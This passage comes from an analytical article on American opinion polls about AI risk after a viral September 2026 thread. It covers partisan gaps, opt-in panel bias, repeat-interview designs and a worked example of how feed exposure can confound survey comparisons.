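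The widest partisan gap was in an Economist/YouGov poll from September 18–21, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). Republicans may be more reluctant to choose the strongest answer than to say AI poses a risk.

The partisan division may be recent. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking found no significant link between political alignment and overall concern about AI. Its sample was too small to rule out a modest gap, so the result is only weak evidence that the parties moved apart during the following year.

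If X had driven the change, conservatives might well have moved too, since the platform's ranked feed favored conservative accounts in the 2023 experiment and Cruz was among the politicians who took the thread seriously. Party politics seems a more likely explanation. A Republican administration has supported the AI industry, which has given Democrats a partisan reason to distrust the companies and Republicans a reason to defend them. Some of the change could also come from a shift in who identifies as liberal or conservative. If people who worry about technology became more likely to call themselves liberal between 2023 and 2026, concern among liberals would rise without anyone changing their mind about AI.

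### Did any rise last?

No pollster appears to have published answers to the same question about extinction from shortly before September 8, shortly after it, and October or later. Measuring a rise and how quickly it faded would require all three.

Polls from the autumn show that Americans remained negative about AI. Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post on October 9–13. Roser reports that 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good." The AP-NORC poll, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, came out the same month. Those results are equally consistent with a lasting effect from September and with the longer decline.

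Roser left out polls by companies such as YouGov because anyone can sign up for their panels. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% when it asked randomly recruited people the same question. This gap is a good reason to distrust the level of concern in an opt-in poll. It matters less for a trend, provided that the same kinds of people keep signing up and answering in the same way.

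The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) can better measure individual change because it interviews many of the same people again. It asked about 1,300 people its main AI questions each time, first in February and March 2026 and then in June and July. Another round with the same questions would show how those people's views had changed since before the thread.

Interviewing the same people again also makes small changes easier to detect. With two separate samples of 1,320 people, chance could produce a gap of about 3.8 points on a question that divides people evenly. If the same people answer both times and their answers have a correlation of 0.7, that margin is multiplied by √(1 − 0.7), or about 0.55, and falls to roughly 2.1 points. A 3-point rise like the one in the Reuters/Ipsos poll would then exceed the margin. But a lasting rise would show only that people held a belief for longer,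 and they might still rank AI far below prices and health care.

### Platform use and beliefs about AI

No published poll appears to have tested whether people who use X, YouTube or TikTok worry more about extinction from AI than people who don't. The closest results compare people by their knowledge or use of AI. In the late-2024 survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. YouGov's 2023 data, described in the first section, showed a similar pattern for people who often used AI tools.

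Any of these links could run in either direction. People may become worried by reading about AI, or read about it because they are worried. Feed ranking makes the direction harder to determine because it shows warnings to people who seem likely to react to them, so whether someone sees a warning depends partly on the interests they already had.

A made-up example shows how much the concern of people who saw a post can differ from that of people who didn't, even if the post had no effect. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 adults follow AI news closely and 60% of them are concerned about extinction, compared with 40% of the other 700. Half of the first group and a tenth of the second see Coxon's thread, and nobody changes their mind.

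| | Follow AI news | Don't follow it | Total | Share concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the thread | 150 (90 concerned) | 70 (28 concerned) | 220 | 54% |
| Didn't see it | 150 (90 concerned) | 630 (252 concerned) | 780 | 44% |

A pollster would find that people who saw the thread were 10 points more likely to be concerned. The whole gap comes from who was likely to see it. Comparing people within each group would remove the gap in this example, but a real survey can't ask about every interest or habit that might matter. It also relies on people's memories, and someone who read three articles about Coxon may wrongly remember seeing the thread.

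Following the same people over time helps because researchers can compare how much each person's views changed instead of only their final views. But people who saw the thread probably also saw more of the news about Amodei's essay and the OpenAI incidents, so researchers still couldn't attribute a larger change among them to the thread alone.

If a survey was already under way when Coxon posted, researchers could also compare people who answered on September 6 or 7 with those who answered on September 9 or 10, since neither group chose its date because of the thread. The two groups would still differ somewhat, because some people reply to surveys quickly and others need reminders, and the result would reflect all the news from those days, not just the thread. But the comparison would at least separate the effect of that week from the slow decline in opinion over the previous year.
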